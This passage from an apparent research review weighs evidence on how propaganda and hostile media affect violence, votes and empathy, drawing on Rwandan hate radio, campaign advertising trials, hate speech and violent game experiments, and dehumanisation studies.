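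RTLM's content was suited to coordination as well as persuasion. Danning notes that it named individuals as enemies, sometimes told listeners where to find them, and broadcast the licence plates of people trying to escape. The station also made clear that the new government would not punish anyone for killing Tutsi or taking their property. Listeners who no longer expected punishment could act differently without feeling any differently about the victims.

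Altogether, Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants to the station, or 10% of the total. The share is much higher for militia violence (29%) than for other civilian violence (6.5%), and spillovers account for most of the militia figure. But civilians make up over half of the 51,000 because they far outnumbered militia members, and the estimate for them is less certain. The evidence for the total is therefore weaker than the evidence that RTLM increased militia violence.

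The calculation also assumes that the government would not have spread its message in other ways if the station had gone silent. The commander of the United Nations force in Rwanda at the time, Roméo Dallaire, asked other countries to jam RTLM. American officials put the cost at around $4 million and decided against it, partly out of concern for Rwanda's sovereignty and free speech. If the estimate is even roughly right, jamming could have prevented a good deal of violence, although the organisers might have made more use of Radio Rwanda or messengers.

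### Challenges to the Rwandan result

Danning's main objection is that a radio signal in a village doesn't show who was listening. In nearby countries, people carried portable radios to work and listened in bars, at markets and in other people's houses. Many Rwandans farmed on hillsides, where reception is better than in the valleys. One militia member listened to the radio on the roof of his shop in the mornings, then told people what he had heard. A measure based on coverage would count some of his neighbours as unexposed.

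This is a weakness, but it doesn't necessarily make the estimate too high. If people in badly covered villages often heard RTLM anyway, the two groups of villages differed less in exposure than they appear to on the map, and the comparison would tend to understate the station's effect. The objection is more damaging if the errors vary with features of the terrain that are also related to violence. As a possible example, Danning points to a government programme that had moved many households to either hillsides or valley bottoms. The shape of the local hills may have influenced both where people settled and how well the software predicted their reception.

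Danning also notes that 34% of households owned a radio, while RTLM's signal reached only about 20% of the population. He takes this gap as a hint that the coverage data leave out some listeners. But Radio Rwanda had eight transmitters and RTLM had two, so many people would have had a reason to own a radio even where they could not receive RTLM.

He then tested whether a village's RTLM coverage helps predict how many people took part. He fitted the original model to three-quarters of the villages, used it to predict the remaining quarter, and repeated this with many random splits. Given two villages, the model picked the one with more violence 64.4% of the time when it included RTLM coverage and 64.5% when it did not. For militia violence, the figure was 63.7% with or without coverage.

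Danning concludes that coverage is probably a poor measure of listening. The test shows that coverage was not one of the main reasons some villages were more violent than others. It is weaker evidence against an effect of the size that Yanagizawa-Drott reports, in which a typical difference in coverage changed participation by about an eighth. Villages differed for so many other reasons that a change of that size would seldom alter which of two villages ranked higher.

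Other researchers have found less of a role for radio. Nyseth Brehm analysed the killing by commune and found no significant relationship with RTLM coverage. Comparing whole communes brings back the problem of where the station put its transmitters, which weakens the contradiction with the earlier findings. Scott Straus's interviews with 210 perpetrators are harder to discount. Most said radio was not the main reason they had joined in. Typically, local leaders and groups of violent young men went from house to house and recruited others. Straus also notes that RTLM's most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing was over.

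These accounts are compatible with an effect of around 10%, especially if the station mainly encouraged a small number of hardliners who then recruited other people in person. They contradict the popular idea that hate radio turned a peaceful population into killers.

### Audiences that already hate

If propaganda mostly activates people who are already hostile, its effect should depend on how hostile the audience already was. The clearest example comes from Nazi Germany, where Adena and colleagues, whose findings Danning summarises, compared areas with stronger and weaker radio signals. Exposure to Nazi radio increased denunciations of Jews to the authorities and antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer* in areas where antisemitism had historically been strong, but had the opposite effect where it had historically been weak. Adena and colleagues also used local radio subscriptions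 to confirm that a stronger signal meant more listeners, which answers the objection Danning raises about Rwanda.

Nazi radio propaganda failed in less antisemitic areas even though the government controlled the radio and could repeat its message without contradiction. A near-monopoly apparently could not create hatred everywhere, but it may have let the government tell antisemites that the state was on their side. Some people might have wanted to denounce a neighbour for years and done it only when it seemed safe or likely to bring a reward.

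The internet may work in a similar way. Chan and colleagues, also in Danning's review, found that the arrival of broadband in the United States increased racial hate crimes only in areas where racism was already higher. Broadband brings access to far more than propaganda, so the study can't show whether users were reading hateful material, finding others who shared their views or doing something else online. But the pattern is hard to explain if the internet makes people in general more racist.

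Studies of mobile phones come closer to isolating the effect of coordination, since a phone network has no message of its own. Danning cites three studies that found better mobile coverage was associated with more violent collective action in Africa, and one that found fewer insurgent attacks in Iraq where coverage was better. Phones help people organise attacks but may also help residents report them, so better means of coordination don't always favour those who want violence.

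Propaganda can also affect people it was not meant for. After the wars in the former Yugoslavia, many Croats near the border could pick up Serbian radio. DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012) studied its effects in *Cross-border media and nationalism*. Danning reports that residents of villages with better reception gave more support to extreme Croatian nationalist parties, and that a survey confirmed that many of them listened. So the broadcasts seem to have made Croats more hostile to the side that produced them, an effect that audience size alone would not reveal.

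Crabtree and colleagues found no link between access to West German television and protests in East Germany. Gagliarducci and colleagues, by contrast, used disruption from sunspots to study BBC broadcasts to Italy near the end of the Second World War, and found that reception was associated with the level of resistance activity. Foreign broadcasts can apparently affect political action in some places and not in others, but two cases are too few to explain why.

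Radio has also reduced ethnic division. Researchers later used the same Rwandan hills to compare villages with good and bad reception of Radio Rwanda, by then the station of the government that had ended the genocide, and found less division where reception was better. Other researchers tested a reconciliation drama in a randomised trial. The Radio Rwanda result is a counterweight to the German evidence, because Rwandans had strong reasons to distrust one another after the genocide. It suggests that existing hostility limits what a broadcaster can do but doesn't fully determine it.

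RTLM's effect in 1994 also depended on characteristics of the audience other than hostility. The station had less effect in communes where more Hutu had been to primary school or could read. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that literate people had access to newspapers with other views, which fits the evidence on competition between television channels. RTLM also had less effect on ordinary civilians where the Tutsi were a larger share of the population, perhaps because attacking them seemed more dangerous. That explanation concerns the attackers' fear for themselves, not their feelings towards the Tutsi.

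### Why violence does not measure empathy

A rise in killing doesn't prove that propaganda destroyed people's concern for the victims, because people may also have killed for gain or out of fear. Some perpetrators described the killing as a way to get rich, and talked about the cattle and sheet metal they had taken. One called the work "draining and often disgusting" but still better than farming poor land. Others had reason to be afraid, since RTLM treated Hutu who refused to take part as accomplices of the enemy, and militias and soldiers killed thousands of Hutu who opposed the genocide.

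Rwanda's prosecution records are an imperfect measure of lost empathy. They would include a man who joined an attack because he feared for his own life, even if his neighbour's suffering distressed him as much as it would have a year earlier. They would also leave out a listener who had lost all concern for the Tutsi but never attacked anyone because he was too old or lived where there were none. The data on denunciations in Germany and hate crimes in the United States have the same limitation.

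RTLM regularly called the Tutsi cockroaches, and this dehumanising language could have weakened listeners' concern for them. Hills determined which villages could receive the station, but every village with a signal received the insults together with false reports of a plot, threats, the promise of impunity and directions to particular victims. Comparing villages therefore can't separate the effect of the dehumanising language from the effect of the rest of the broadcasts.

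## Randomised trials of advertisements, news and drama

A researcher who controlled a radio station could make two versions of a broadcast, one with insults and one without, and randomly assign listeners to hear one or the other. With enough listeners, the two groups would be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody recorded. If their views later differed by more than chance could explain, the insults would have to be the cause.

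Randomised trials have limits, though. Broadcasting calls for murder to find out whether they work would be unethical, so researchers test mild or well-meant content, or political advertisements that campaigns wanted to run anyway. Participants usually have to consent, and people who do may not be typical. Researchers can also rarely control what someone watches for more than a few weeks. Trials therefore provide fairly trustworthy evidence about limited exposure to safe messages, but much less about years of exposure to dangerous ones.

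### Political advertising and canvassing

Most of the trials on voting come from American elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, home visits and advertising, and added nine new studies. A few of the 49 relied on natural variation or before-and-after comparisons instead of random assignment. Its best estimate from the 40 earlier experiments is that contact in the last two months before a general election wins over about one voter in 800, with an upper bound of about one in 175.

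Their own studies tested door-to-door canvassing, which they expected to be the most persuasive kind of contact. Many people don't open the door, and those who do may differ from the rest, so the researchers compared only people who had answered. Canvassers gave some of these voters the political message and others a placebo conversation with the same opening. The surveys covered many other subjects, which made it harder for voters to connect the questions with the visit. In the randomised experiments with results from the final two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect was −0.005 SD, or practically zero.

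The canvassers seem to have been competent. The same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points in a Philadelphia mayoral primary, and raised turnout by nearly two points in North Carolina in the 2016 general election.

Timing seems to matter a lot. Four studies measured the effect of early contact and then surveyed the voters again. Three also tested the same kind of contact late in the campaign. The table gives approximate effects in percentage points. Only the effects in the first column of figures are statistically significant.

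| Contact | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured again later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television advertisements, governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Canvassing, Ohio Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

The effect of the television advertisements was gone within a week. The first survey alone would have shown successful persuasion in all four cases, but none of it would have been detectable on election day.

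Kalla and Broockman explain the pattern by the information voters already have. Early in a campaign, a canvasser may be the first person to mention an issue. Later, voters have heard both sides from the news and kept the information they care about. Most also have a party and can use the party label to decide how to vote. Campaigns on ballot measures, where no party label appears, had an average effect of 3.2 points, even though most contact took place close to the vote. In North Carolina, canvassers ended their visits by leaving literature about two other contests. The literature raised support for the favoured candidate in a non-partisan judicial race, but its effect in the partisan race for governor was too small to distinguish from chance.

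Campaigns sometimes find voters they can move, but the work is expensive. Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, a group that supported abortion rights surveyed voters and wrote only to those who agreed with it, many of whom didn't know that the sitting senator often voted the other way. The letters corrected this and shifted the vote by about four points. They appear to have changed what recipients knew rather than their preferences, since the recipients already supported abortion rights. In North Carolina, the flyers about the governor criticised a law restricting which toilets transgender people could use. The organisation had to run an experiment to learn that the flyers appeared to move black voters towards the Democratic candidate and white voters away from him.

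In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested the common theory that advertisements with small average effects have large effects when the right message reaches the right person. If so, campaigns could gain a lot from microtargeting, which means using data about each person to choose their message. In each of 29 weeks during the 2016 presidential campaign, they showed a new sample of Americans either current campaign advertisements or, as a placebo, a car insurance advertisement. Altogether they ran 59 experiments on 49 advertisements with 34,000 people.

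On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded to a similar degree. The true effects on voting intentions varied between experiments with a standard deviation of about two percentage points, so the small average is unlikely to hide an advertisement that converts large numbers of people.

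Coppock and colleagues found some evidence against the explanation based on timing. They tested some advertisements in several different weeks, and each worked about equally well every time. However, one of their four broader analyses showed effects shrinking as the election approached, and differences between effects this small are hard to measure.

These experiments relied on survey responses. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) instead ran online advertisements in randomly chosen voting precincts and compared actual vote shares. They also found a small effect.

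### Removing political advertisements from social media

*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) tested what happened when political advertisements were removed from people's feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. This comes closer to measuring the effect of a whole campaign than showing people one more advertisement partway through it. The trials had 36,906 participants on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced every political advertisement in some participants' feeds with a non-political one. The participants knew that their feeds might change but not that the study concerned advertising. Meta collaborated on the research but could not block publication.

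Facebook users in the comparison group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week. Removing these advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, turnout, donations or opinions of the candidates. The estimates rule out effects on polarisation larger than 0.043 SD. That is a tight limit for one study, but Americans' preference for their own party over the other has grown by only about 0.021 SD a year since 1978. Six weeks of advertising could therefore have increased polarisation by as much as two years of that growth.

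About 46% of the presidential advertisements asked for donations, and only 26% aimed to persuade. Campaigns mostly showed their advertisements to their own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer than people who had made up their minds. The result is therefore better evidence of how campaigns used Facebook in 2020 than of what advertisers could achieve there by trying to change minds.

Advertising can be worth buying even when it has no detectable effect on the electorate. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the extra presidential advertising for a user's own party cost about $1.39 per person over the six weeks. At that price, their results are compatible with anything from no benefit to 30 votes added to a candidate's lead per $1,000. An earlier study of television advertising put the figure at about six. An influence operation with a small budget could likewise have an effect that is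 too small for a very large trial to detect but large enough to justify the cost.

The design also misses some effects, because people whose feeds had no advertisements may still have heard about them from friends and relatives who saw them. As in most trials of this sort, the participants were people who agreed to take part. The trial also covered only the last weeks of a contest in which most voters had decided long before.

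### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

People can spend many hours a week watching a news channel, compared with seconds on an advertisement. For *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN, a rival channel, for a month. Donald Trump was president at the time, and the researchers expected Fox to leave out information that reflected badly on him.

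According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, the trial had 763 participants. The researchers offered 304 of them $15 an hour to switch from Fox to CNN, and the other 459 carried on as usual. In September 2020, the paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) reports that participants said they usually watched Fox for about 14 hours a week. Some 92% called themselves Republicans. The paid group's exposure to CNN was therefore long compared with any advertisement, but less than half the time they usually spent watching Fox.

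The paid viewers learned a substantial amount about the subjects CNN covered, and their attitudes on those subjects became more moderate. Broockman and Kalla did not find the backfire that some psychologists would have predicted, in which people argue against unwelcome information and end up more convinced of their original view.

In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, they attribute the result to "partisan coverage filtering", in which a channel chooses what to report according to whether it helps the channel's side. The trial is good evidence that this selection affects what people believe, even when nothing a channel reports is false.

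CJR reports no change in the viewers' party identity or in their views on race, climate and policing. This suggests that they learned new information without changing their values. But a month is a short time to change someone's values, and lifelong party loyalties would be hard to shift.

Before the trial, these people had watched less than half an hour of CNN a month, although they presumably had access to it. At $15 an hour, the switch cost about $87 per viewer per week, so keeping a million Fox viewers on CNN would cost around $87 million a week. PolitiFact quoted Broockman as saying that partisan media have power partly because "its consumers don't want to watch alternatives".

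Information that could change people's minds has limited effect if few people want to see it. Offering accurate news to a propagandist's audience may achieve very little if the audience prefers the propaganda. Low demand also protects people from hostile operations, since a foreign government's channel has to attract viewers too.

Entertainment is one way round the problem. Many of the Croats who picked up Serbian radio after the Yugoslav wars listened mainly for non-political programmes, according to Silva and colleagues, but they also heard the nationalist content.

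### Drama and perceived norms

Rwandan radio has also broadcast *Musekeweya*, a drama about two fictional villages that reconcile after a history of violence between them. Silva and colleagues report that listeners became more trusting of other groups and better at imagining the genocide from another group's point of view.

In an experiment in Rwanda, Elizabeth Levy Paluck and Donald Green tested whether radio could encourage people to think independently and solve problems together. Listeners became more willing to say unwelcome things, for example that people in their community didn't trust one another. They were also more likely to think that people who disagree should say so and, in a hypothetical case, more likely to work together to feed hungry refugees. Their personal preferences about mixing with other groups did not change.

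Silva and colleagues take this as evidence that the programme changed listeners' sense of what people should do but not their basic attitudes. The increase in trust could fit this interpretation, even though trust sounds like an attitude. Trusting people partly means predicting how they will behave, and a drama could change that prediction without making listeners like the other group any more.

Perceived norms can affect behaviour in much the same way as the coordination that may have helped RTLM organise killings. Suppose a woman hears her neighbour being beaten and wants to report it, but expects the village to take the husband's side. Then she hears a popular drama in which villagers support someone who reports a beating, and she knows that everyone else heard it too. Reporting now looks safer, although her opinion of wife-beating hasn't changed. The same mechanism could also support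 a harmful norm, so a drama in which villagers praised the husband might keep her quiet.

The Ugandan videos that made viewers more willing to report domestic violence fit this account. They had no discernible effect on how much viewers thought abused women suffered, or on viewers' acceptance of gender equality. This is only indirect evidence about empathy, because believing that someone suffers is different from caring about it. But it suggests that people can become more willing to help victims without thinking that the victims suffer more than they had believed.

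Similarly, a Nigerian film that showed characters reporting corruption led more citizens to report it. Experiments have also found that mass media can increase HIV testing and the use of treatments for malaria, diarrhoea and pneumonia. Health campaigns like these have an advantage over political ones because they face no opposing campaign.

### Why years of broadcasting might do more

These trials mostly find small effects or none, while some natural experiments on broadcasting report large ones. Part of the gap arises because the two kinds of study measure different quantities. On the better data, the arrival of Fox News raised the Republican vote share by less than half a point, which is below the 0.7-point estimate for a single advertisement. But everyone in the advertising trials saw the advertisement, while the Fox figure is an average over whole towns, where most people watched little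 or no Fox. The effect on Fox viewers must therefore have been considerably larger than the average.

They also watched for much longer. Whether watching for longer produces a larger effect depends on how quickly the effect fades. Suppose each week of watching a channel moves viewers by 0.02 SD, and half of the accumulated effect disappears before the next week. After a month the total is just under 0.04 SD, and it never exceeds 0.04 however long people watch. If only 2% disappears each week, the total is about 0.08 SD after a month and 0.65 SD after a year. A month-long trial with several hundred people could hardly distinguish 0.04 from 0.08, so it couldn't show whether to expect 0.04 or 0.65 SD after a year.

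The campaign trials suggest that the effects of advertisements fade quickly, which is evidence against a large build-up. But a broadcaster may not need its effects to build up, because it can renew them every day. Fox News was still on the air when voters in the towns that carried it went to the polls, whereas the canvassers in Ohio had visited once, about two months before the vote. Some of the power of long exposure may come from reaching people when they decide, in which case the effect should shrink if the broadcasts stop.

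The settings also differ in how much competing messaging people hear and how loyal they are to a party. By the end of an American presidential race, voters have heard every argument several times and most already support a party. Russian viewers in 1999 had only one independent national channel, and they could not have been attached to a post-Soviet party for decades. The trials' null results may apply well to a late advertisement in a rich and divided democracy but poorly to a new conflict about which people have heard only one side. A government that controls the media can keep out competing messages, which leaves its audience in something like the early stage of a campaign, when messages still work.

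Finally, some of the gap may come from which results researchers publish. Coppock and colleagues reported all 59 of their experiments. They point out that if they had published only the statistically significant effects on candidates' ratings, readers would have seen four results. One was an effect of more than 0.4 points in the intended direction (the paper first printed 0.5, which the *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrected). The other three were in the opposite direction, one of them by nearly 0.5 points. Someone could have built a theory of why political advertising backfires from these four results, although the full set shows a small average effect in the intended direction.

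Kalla and Broockman asked other researchers for results and heard of at least five more experiments that had found no effect and nobody had written up. Similar results may be missing from the natural experiments, since a researcher who finds that a broadcast made no difference may move on to another broadcast.

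## Laboratory and survey evidence on empathy and dehumanisation

Trials and natural experiments on broadcasting mostly measure votes, opinions and behaviour, so they don't show whether hostile media reduce concern for the people they attack. A voter can switch parties, or a radio listener can begin to trust another ethnic group, without caring any more or less about anyone's suffering. Psychologists have studied this concern more directly, typically by showing volunteers hostile or sympathetic material and testing them straight afterwards. They can control exactly what people see, but the exposure usually lasts only a few minutes, the samples are often small, and no measure captures empathy fully.

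### How researchers measure empathy and dehumanisation

The cheapest way to measure empathy is to ask people about themselves. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a common questionnaire, gives separate scores for empathic concern, taking other people's perspectives and feeling distress when others suffer. Its questions are about how people generally behave, so it could easily miss a loss of concern for a particular group.

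Researchers can instead ask about a specific person in pain. Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect*, had volunteers watch another man receive electric shocks and rate how painful the shocks were for him and how unpleasant they themselves found them. The first rating is a belief about the other man's pain, and the second is closer to affective empathy. Neither shows whether the volunteer would have tried to stop the shocks. People may also report more sympathy than they feel, especially for a minority, because indifference looks bad.

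Brain imaging can detect responses that people may be unwilling to admit. Some of the regions that respond to a person's own pain, chiefly the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, also respond when that person sees someone else in pain. But a stronger response doesn't necessarily mean more concern. Fox, Sobhani and Aziz-Zadeh (2013), in *Witnessing hateful people in pain modulates brain activity*, scanned Jewish men while they watched videos of antisemitic and tolerant people in pain. Both the pain-related regions and regions involved in reward responded more to the antisemites. The men may have been paying closer attention to the antisemites' pain, or enjoying it.

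Brain responses can also be an unreliable measure of an individual's empathy. Lengersdorff and colleagues scanned the same men before and after a two-week experiment and found almost no correlation between their first and second brain responses to someone else's pain. The men's ratings of how unpleasant they found the shocks were far more stable, with a correlation of about 0.9. Researchers can still compare the average brain responses of two groups, but they need more people to detect a change when the measure is this unstable.

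The best-known measure of blatant dehumanisation is the "ascent of man" scale. It shows five silhouettes, from an ancestor on all fours to an upright human, and people rate how "evolved" a group is from 0 to 100. Researchers often subtract this rating from the same person's rating of a comparison group, such as Christians. Critics suspect that someone who rates a rival group at 40 may only be choosing the rudest answer available.

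Costly helping, such as giving money away in a dictator game, is the most direct measure of prosocial motivation, although people may give to look generous or because they think others expect it. A bigger problem is that researchers on hostile media rarely use this measure. The main experiments on hate speech, violent games and humanising videos relied on ratings, questionnaires and brain scans.

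### Reading hate speech

Someone who reads insults about a minority every day may stop finding them shocking. Psychologists call this desensitisation, a weaker reaction after repeated exposure. Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018), in *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, proposed that desensitisation also makes people think worse of the minority. They tested the idea in Poland with two national surveys and one experiment.

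*Hate speech breeds hate, says new research* (The Journalist's Resource, 2017) describes an experiment in which 39 students read an online forum containing hate speech and 36 others read harmless comments. All the students then answered questions about whether they would accept members of minorities as neighbours, co-workers or relatives, and afterwards rated how offensive the hateful comments were. The students who had started with hate speech were more prejudiced and found the comments less offensive.

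The difference in prejudice is evidence that hate speech can have an immediate effect, although the sample was small. It is less certain that the students became prejudiced because they lost their sensitivity, since they answered the questions about prejudice before they rated the comments, and the results can't show which change came first. The first group had also already read the comments it rated, and might have found new insults as offensive as before.

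The surveys covered 1,007 adults and 682 teenagers. People who often came across hate speech tended to find it less offensive, and those who found it less offensive tended to be more prejudiced. Among adults who found it equally offensive, however, those who saw more of it were less prejudiced, a result the researchers could not explain. People who sympathise with minorities may notice hate speech more, or follow accounts that attract it. If so, people's answers about how often they see hate speech partly reflect how much they already care about it. None of the three studies measured empathy.

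Pluta, Mazurek and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms of the ability to understand others' pain*, tested whether hate speech affects empathy itself. They considered three possibilities: hate speech might widen the gap between empathy for one's own group and for outsiders, make people think less about the minds of the targeted group without changing how they see their own, or numb people to everyone's pain.

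Thirty young Poles took part, 15 in each group. In the scanner, one group read hateful comments about Arabs and Muslims, and the other read comments on subjects such as the economy. The comments on other subjects were also often rude, which helps to separate the effect of attacking a minority from the effect of general unpleasantness. Between batches of comments, both groups read short stories about men with Polish or Arab names and faces. In some stories the man suffered a painful injury, such as cutting his finger with a knife, and in others nothing painful happened.

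The stories about pain activated the pain-related regions in both groups, and hate speech made no significant difference to that response. The groups differed in the right temporoparietal junction, a region that helps people work out what others think and want. In the group exposed to hateful comments, this region was less active during painful stories than during painless ones. The other group showed no clear difference. The pattern was the same for Polish and Arab characters, and Pluta and colleagues conclude that hate speech numbs people to others in general.

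That conclusion goes further than the data. If the finding is real, it is mainly about theory of mind, not concern for others. The researchers did not measure helping. With only 15 people in each group, one or two unusual participants could have strongly affected the result.

Participants who had read hate speech rated their own empathy for people in pain at 3.23 out of 4, compared with 3.55 in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is nearly half an SD, and an experiment of this size would have a good chance of detecting only differences of about one SD or more. The ratings therefore neither confirm a loss of empathy nor rule out a fairly large one.

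A larger body of research supports the effect on prejudice but adds little on empathy. *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 55 studies. In experiments, hateful content worsened attitudes towards the targeted groups by an average of 0.41 SD (interval from almost zero to 0.82). It also lowered trust between groups by an average of 0.31 SD, based on only two results. It did not increase support for political violence, which fits the weak effect of extremist media that Wolfowicz and colleagues found in their earlier review.

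Madriaza and colleagues found that exposure to hate was associated with violent behaviour offline, but this finding is based on two correlational results, and violent people may seek out hateful material. They do not report an average effect on empathy among their main results. They describe research in which bystanders who often saw online hate were less likely to step in. Stepping in is closer to a measure of helping, but people may stay out of arguments because they have learned that intervening is useless or brings abuse.

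*Cognitive and Emotional Responses to Russian State-Sponsored Media Narratives in International Audiences* tested real propaganda but also did not measure empathy. In four experiments, about 1,400 Swedish and Dutch adults read either neutral facts or articles on the same subjects from the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, which portrayed the participants' country as overrun by crime or as morally deviant. The articles changed several responses, but the questions covered trust, anger, fear, shame and disgust. A reader who becomes angrier about crime may or may not care less about migrants.

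### Violent games and the pain of others

The claim that media can numb people to suffering is older than research on online hate. Much of the evidence comes from studies of violent video games, and early experiments seemed to support the claim. An influential meta-analysis estimated the loss of empathy and sensitivity to violence at about 0.4 SD. Many of the studies behind such estimates compared regular players with other people, and less empathic people may be more likely to choose violent games.

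The experiments avoided that problem but were very short. Participants in those covered by two major reviews played for an average of 22 minutes, and researchers usually tested them immediately afterwards. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, argue that such results mostly reflect priming, in which violent images briefly bring aggressive thoughts to mind. They believe the effect may be gone within minutes.

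Their own trial lasted much longer. They randomly assigned 90 adults who seldom played games to *Grand Theft Auto V*, a violent crime game, to *The Sims 3*, a game about everyday life, or to no game. The *Grand Theft Auto V* group played for about 35 hours on average over eight weeks. The researchers tested everyone before the eight weeks, at least a day after the last session and again two months later, and found no significant change in empathy, aggression or anything else they measured. The average questionnaire score for empathic concern fell from 2.58 to 2.52 among those who played the violent game, and from 2.60 to 2.50 among those who played no game.

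This is good evidence against a large lasting effect but weaker evidence against a small one. Only 77 people, split between three groups, finished the study. The researchers ran 208 statistical tests, of which about ten would have looked significant by chance, so they required very strong evidence before counting any result. A small real effect would probably have failed that requirement. The players could also avoid violence in the game.

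Lengersdorff and colleagues controlled the violence more tightly. They recruited 89 men who had not played violent games for at least a year and assigned them to one of two versions of *Grand Theft Auto V*. One group earned bonuses for killing as many characters as they could, while the other played a version without violence and earned bonuses for photographing characters. After seven hours of play over two weeks, the men in the first group had killed an average of about 2,800 characters each.

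All the men then watched the electric shocks again. They rated painful shocks to the other man about 35 points more unpleasant to watch than painless ones, on a 100-point scale. This difference fell by less than one point among the men who had played the violent version, compared with the photographers. The researchers calculated that their data were 7.7 times as likely if violent play had no effect on these ratings as if it reduced empathy. The men's ratings of violent photographs showed no loss of sensitivity either. The brain scans gave similar results, but they add little evidence because the measure was so unreliable.

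*Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* defends the older findings by arguing that the typical effect of violent games is modest, so some studies will inevitably miss it. This is a fair point about any single trial, but Lengersdorff and colleagues designed theirs to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, smaller than the low end of the earlier estimate. If the true effect were 0.2 SD, their best measure would have had only about an even chance of detecting it.

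The men were also adults with little interest in violent games, and keen players can easily play for 16 hours in two weeks. The trials therefore don't rule out an effect on children or on people who play heavily for years, but they make it unlikely that playing violent games for a few weeks causes a lasting loss of empathy as large as the early studies suggested.

The longer game trials also cast doubt on the idea that hate speech numbs people to everyone's pain. Seven hours of graphic killing did not have that effect, so it would be surprising if a quarter of an hour of rude comments did. The hate speech experiments, like the early game studies, tested people almost immediately, so any numbing they caused may have been equally brief. But game characters are fictional, and killing them conveys no message about whether a real minority deserves sympathy. The trials therefore leave open whether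 propaganda can reduce concern for the particular group it attacks.

### Whether dehumanisation leads to violence

Propagandists often compare the people they attack to animals, as Rwanda's hate radio did when it called the Tutsi cockroaches. In a 1975 experiment, Albert Bandura and colleagues found that people behaved more aggressively towards a group after hearing it described as a "rotten, animalistic bunch". In *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization on Support for Intergroup Violence* (2025), Landry, Ghezae and colleagues point out that the description presumably also made people dislike the group, and this dislike alone could explain the aggression.

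According to the traditional theory, dehumanisation weakens moral restraints. Most people would feel guilty about killing a neighbour, but not if they thought of the neighbour as vermin. Critics reply that many perpetrators believe violence is morally right and want their victims to understand why they are suffering. Forcing a prisoner to kneel and apologise before a beating, for example, makes sense only if the attackers think he can feel shame. Perpetrators also call their victims traitors and criminals, and only humans can be either. On this view, words like "cockroach" express hatred of people whom the speaker knows to be human.

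Defenders of the theory answer that people can deny part of someone's humanity without denying all of it. Committed Nazis accepted that Jews were biologically human but believed they lacked the moral qualities of true human beings. A group can then seem both less than human and cunning enough to plot against everyone else. Seeing a group this way could make killing its members feel necessary as well as permissible. If that is right, the wording of propaganda can't settle the dispute, because propagandists could accuse their victims of malice without seeing them as fully human.

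Landry and colleagues combined 120 studies, with about 128,000 participants, to test whether dehumanisation predicts support for violence separately from dislike. Support for violence had a correlation of 0.35 with dehumanisation and 0.16 with dislike. When they included both in the same analysis, only dehumanisation still predicted support for violence. But most of the studies measured dislike only as general coldness towards a group. Stronger feelings, such as hatred and anger, and prejudiced attitudes were better predictors than coldness, so the analysis probably understated the importance of hostility.

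They then surveyed 3,773 people in seven samples connected with four violent conflicts. They also measured anger, hatred, disgust and contempt, and asked whether people thought the other group immoral or stupid. Dehumanisation still predicted support for violence in every sample after adjusting for these responses. The table shows the adjusted difference in support for violence, in SDs, associated with one SD more dehumanisation. It also shows how many people put the other group at 70 or lower on the ascent scale, and how many of those meant it literally.

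| Sample and group rated | Rated the group 70 or lower | Of these, meant it literally | Link with support for violence (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainians, on Russians | 71% | 67% | 0.40 |
| Americans, on three widely hated groups | 55% | 58% | 0.36 |
| Palestinians, on Israelis | not reported | not asked | 0.35 |
| Israelis, on Palestinians | 38% | 54% | 0.31 |
| Russians, on Ukrainians | 15% | 42% | 0.25 |
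| Indian Muslims, on Hindus | 13% | 56% | 0.25 |
| Indian Hindus, on Muslims | 20% | 56% | 0.14 |

Critics of the ascent scale are right that many people use it to express something other than a literal belief, since about 41% of the low ratings in the middle columns were metaphorical. But 59% of the people who gave low ratings said they believed, in some sense, that the group was truly less than human. At the same level of dislike, these people were also more willing to support violence than those who meant their ratings metaphorically.

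In the first column, Ukrainians, whose country Russia had invaded, were almost five times as likely to give Russians a low rating as Russians were to give Ukrainians one. Being attacked is a plausible reason to see the attackers as less than human. If so, violence causes dehumanisation as well as, or perhaps instead of, resulting from it, and surveys taken during a war can't separate these effects.

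An experiment by the same team comes closer to testing causation. For ethical reasons, the team tried to reduce dehumanisation rather than increase it. They randomly assigned 753 Americans to see either nothing or a news article and video about Russian soldiers who had disobeyed orders or expressed guilt about the invasion. The material reduced dehumanisation of Russian soldiers by 0.48 SD and support for war crimes against them by 0.40 SD.

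The material also reduced every kind of dislike the researchers measured. In a statistical analysis, reduced dehumanisation accounted for more of the fall in support for war crimes than a reduction in any form of dislike did. But the researchers randomly assigned only the material, and they measured all the possible causes at about the same time. People may instead have learned that some soldiers were unwilling participants, decided that such men did not deserve to die, and then rated them as more human and less hateful.

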